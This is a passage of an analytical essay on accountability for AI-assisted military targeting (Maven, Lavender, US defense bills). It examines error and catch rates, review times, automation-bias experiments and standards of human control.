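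The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a committee draft whose definition of an incident includes events where AI causes, or could foreseeably cause, unintended harm. Another provision would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The update would have to address auditability and human responsibility, but the Pentagon would write the details.

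### The final 2027 defense act

There was still no final act on December 3, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A Senate vote to move toward debating the bill had failed on July 14, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. By December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was trying to attach the defense act to a bill that would keep the government open after December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the text of a deal could appear that weekend, but negotiators were still arguing over military funding and limits on operations against Iran.

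It is therefore too early to know which of the AI provisions will survive. None of those described above would require the Pentagon to publish a misidentification rate or a review time. Kelly's own bill comes closest to public disclosure. It would give the test office 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together, but the public would not learn how the systems performed in those tests.

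### Who has to take the figures on trust

Confidential reporting is much better than no reporting. Members of the defense committees can question officials, read classified records and cut funding, and a commander who expects their questions has a reason to keep good logs. But the committees depend on the Pentagon to hand over what they ask for, and the Minab report shows that the Pentagon can withhold it for months. A senator who learned in a classified briefing that one flag in ten was wrong could not tell voters. Everyone else would have to trust that the committees had asked the right questions and acted on the answers.

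The arguments for secrecy are convincing against publishing live error rates or error rates for particular conditions, and fairly strong against publishing very short review times while the same procedure is still in use. They are weak against publishing a yearly error rate that covers several campaigns, comes out after a delay and has passed an independent audit. An enemy would gain little from that figure, and the public would not have to take the military's word for it.

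Even then, al-Rawi's relatives would not know whether software flagged the car beside him. The military could tell them without revealing how the software works or how often it fails, and the enemy already knows the car was hit. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, none of the Senate bills they compared addresses how the Pentagon should respond when AI has contributed to civilian harm, including by investigating after a strike.

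## Whether the figures would show that humans are in control

Whether people control the outcome depends largely on how many of the software's mistakes they catch. A military could publish an audited misidentification rate and an accurate average review time and still give the wrong impression, because neither figure measures how many mistakes are caught. The misidentification rate describes the software's mistakes before anyone checks them, and the average review time doesn't show what people noticed while they looked.

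### What a misidentification rate measures

The share of a system's flags that are wrong differs from the share of civilians it wrongly flags. Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 names. If 3,700 of them were civilians, a number assumed here only for illustration, the misidentification rate would be 10 percent. The false-positive rate, which is the share of civilians examined who were wrongly flagged, would be only about 0.16 percent, because Lavender reportedly rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. An army that wanted to look careful could truthfully publish only the lower rate.

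The gap between the two rates depends on how rare militants are. In a city of the same size with only 3,700 militants, a system that found every one of them and wrongly flagged 0.16 percent of civilians would produce about 7,400 names, half of them wrong.

A single error rate for a whole list can also hide the effect of lowering the threshold. Suppose 5 percent of the 20,000 people whom a system rates highest are wrongly flagged. The army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, of which 20 percent are wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises to only about 12 percent, well below the 20 percent that an analyst working through the new names will encounter.

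The definition of a militant can matter even more. Suppose that in a sample of 300 people, checkers find 30 who have no link to an armed group and another 30 who work for a ministry the group runs. The error rate is 10 percent if the ministry workers count as militants and 20 percent if they don't. Sampling adds uncertainty too. With 30 errors in 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent, so a rate of 12 percent the next year would not show that the system had got worse.

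### How accurate Maven is

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from early tests and are now out of date. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and 30 percent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article about Maven in Ukraine (York 2024).

These are not misidentification rates either. If Maven recognizes 60 of 100 tanks, it has missed or mislabeled 40, but we still don't know how many other things it labeled as tanks. If it also flagged five trucks as tanks, about 8 percent of its tank flags would be wrong. If it flagged 60 trucks, half would be wrong.

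There seems to be no newer public number. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from the agency, says Maven has helped commands with several objectives, including improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page doesn't give a rate or describe a test, and it is unclear from the wording whether the models have already reached that level.

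A single current error rate would be of limited use, because accuracy depends on where the military uses the software, and a rate measured in one war may be badly wrong at the start of the next. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, reports that Maven's image recognition was trained on Middle Eastern and Afghan data. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the group says, the software was not useful for following refugees there until its developers added satellite images from Ukraine.

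### How many mistakes the reviewers catch

Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and two teams review the same list.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Right flags rejected, out of 900 | 18 | 45 |
| Flags approved | 962 | 875 |
| Wrong flags among those approved | 80 (8.3 percent) | 20 (2.3 percent) |

The misidentification rate is 10 percent for both teams, and they might well spend the same time on each flag. But Team A approves four times as many wrong targets because its catch rate, the share of the system's wrong flags that reviewers reject, is 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for Team B. Neither of the reported Lavender figures gives a catch rate.

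If 20 of the 100 people wrongly flagged were women, B.'s 20-second check for a man's voice would catch at most 20 percent of the errors, and extending the check to two minutes would not raise that limit.

The rejection rate, the share of all flags that reviewers turn down, is easier to publish because nobody has to work out which flags were wrong. A low rate can be a useful warning, since reviewers who reject almost nothing from a list known to be 10 percent wrong can't be catching many mistakes. But a high rate doesn't prove that the review works. If Team B had picked its 125 rejections at random, it would have removed only 12 or 13 of the wrong flags, and the approved list would still be 10 percent wrong.

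A military could estimate the catch rate, the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject, by checking a random sample of flags after review. The sample would have to be large, because 300 flags might include only 30 wrong ones. If reviewers caught six of those, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent.

Supervisors could get a better estimate by planting errors. They would mix 100 people known to be civilians in with the people the system had flagged, count how many of the 100 the reviewers rejected, and remove the rest of the 100 before anyone planned a strike. The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. If all 100 were women, B.'s check would reject nearly all of them but still miss every man who had borrowed a militant's phone.

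### The pace of strikes in Iran

Without official review times, people have tried to infer them from the pace of American strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Wilbanks and Chappell cite a count by Airwars of 17,000 American and Israeli targets over 40 days, but caution that nobody can say for certain that AI made that pace possible.

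Some reported capacities and goals are even faster. GZERO Media (2026) relays Katrina Manson's report that adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth described an Army goal of making 1,000 decisions in one hour to choose or dismiss targets.

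| Reported pace | Time per target for one reviewer working in sequence |
| --- | --- |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | 203 seconds |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day (capacity) | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (goal) | 3.6 seconds |

The right-hand column is weak evidence of real review times, because no military has one person review every target. If a team of 20 divided up the first day's 1,000 targets and worked around the clock, they could spend about 29 minutes on each. A team of 2,000 could give each target 48 hours of staff time. Both team sizes are realistic. According to CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

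Analysts also prepare many targets before a war starts. The administration had spent weeks planning the attack on Iran, so the final approval on February 28 may have been the last few minutes of a longer process. But a long process can still miss errors. Staff reportedly looked at the Minab site several times over the years without correcting its entry, so the target's total review time could have looked reassuring.

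Fast reviews may also be as careful as slow ones. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analyzing it. By that estimate, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software now gathers the data, an analyst could approve a target in two minutes and still have spent as long thinking about it as before.

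Cukor has an interest in Maven's reputation, though, and the estimate leaves out a possible benefit of gathering data by hand. An analyst who has to collect an image from one system and a report from another may notice that the two conflict. Manson reports that the ability to cross-check is declining as the process speeds up. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not errors. Comparing the share of errors caught before and after the change would help settle the disagreement.

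### Experiments on automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias and have looked for it in a military task in two related experiments.

The earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

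People with the least AI background switched their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. The survey also dates from 2022, when people had far less experience of AI.

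In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Those rates include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

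So the cadets were about half as likely to make a mistake by following the machine. Kahn and colleagues think military training and experience with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. The cadets were still less likely to follow the machine's mistakes after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

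The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of AI. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The paper reports 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

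Neither experiment can show how analysts behave in combat. No lives depended on whether participants identified an aircraft correctly. The cadets did ten rounds, while B. described handling dozens of names a day. Checking a wing shape is much easier than checking whether a man belongs to an armed group. Perhaps most importantly, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst reviewing a flag sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion, which probably makes automation bias worse.

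The experiments also tested individuals, not organizations. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff trust an algorithm too much because standard procedures tell them to, the fault lies with senior officers and not with a biased operator. The Lavender officers described something similar. In a footnote, the paper calls early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post article. It attributes the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If that is right, the important human decision was where to set the threshold, and timing the analysts would reveal little about it.

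Publishing that a system is 90 percent accurate may lead analysts to check it less. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate.

A better machine could therefore lead to a worse list of targets. Suppose engineers cut the number of wrong flags in the worked example from 100 to 50, but Team B then checks less carefully and its catch rate falls from 80 to 20 percent. The team would catch 10 mistakes and approve 40, up from 20 before, even though the published misidentification rate would have improved from 10 to 5 percent.

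### What counts as human control

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for meaningful human control, which roughly means that people have enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. States have not agreed on a definition, and the standards put forward in the United States differ in what they would require of a reviewer.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) quotes this phrase and warns that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing without real human control. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed the requirement. Even if the requirement still applies, "appropriate"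 is so vague that it would be hard to prove with any published figure that the Pentagon had failed to meet it.

The Senate's defense bill is more specific and also covers AI used in targeting. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, it would require that commanders or operators be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which they are using it. These are mostly abilities, which people can have without using. B., for example, presumably could have rejected a name. The bill would also require training in how to question and override the software, and a catch rate would show whether the training worked.

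Human Rights Watch demands that AI systems not outpace their users. In its June briefing, it also says that decision-makers need training, information, time and suitable procedures. A military could test whether the pace is manageable by planting errors at different workloads. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors at ten flags an hour but 30 percent at 60, then 60 an hour would be too many.

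Witnesses made a similar point at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing, which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, had five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and its record includes the original Lavender investigation. If the witnesses are right, the number of approvals is weak evidence of human control, and the rejection and catch rates matter more.

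Only one of these proposals sets a number. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would not cover defensive systems that have to react instantly. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

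The group acknowledges that five seconds is a very low bar. It says that operators need time, but also training, a clear view of why the machine made its recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Its main historical example suggests that five seconds is too short. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the battery's operator had less than ten seconds to react, and the group says that nobody can properly assess and override a recommendation in that time.

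The rule also concerns autonomous engagement, so it would not apply to an analyst approving names for a later strike. If someone did apply it to that work, B.'s 20 seconds would be four times the required minimum.

Different measures would test these standards:

| Standard | What would test it |
| --- | --- |
| "Appropriate" human judgment | Catch rate for each type of target, against a minimum that the Pentagon sets in advance |
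| Ability to intervene, in the Senate bill | Rejection rate, and catch rate on planted errors |
| Speed and scale within users' capacities | Catch rate at different workloads |
| More than formal approval | Catch rate, and how often reviewers open the underlying evidence |
| Five-second minimum before autonomous attack | Shortest decision window, and how often commanders waive the rule |

Review time is still worth recording, but it should be broken down by type of target. Suppose analysts spend an hour on each of 100 buildings and 20 seconds on each of 900 people. The average is more than six minutes, although nine targets in ten got 20 seconds. Publishing the median for each type, or the share of targets approved in under a minute, would reveal the short reviews.

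Access to the evidence is just as important, because a reviewer who sees only a name and a score has nothing to check them against. Maven may make this access easier to measure because, according to CSIS, it combines sensor feeds, possible targets and available weapons in one interface, where staff previously used eight or nine systems. Its logs could record whether an analyst opened the original image and any warning attached to it. An analyst who never opened a file can't have checked it, though opening it doesn't prove that they read it carefully. For Minab, such a log could show who, before the missile was launched, opened the warning that the intelligence was out of date.
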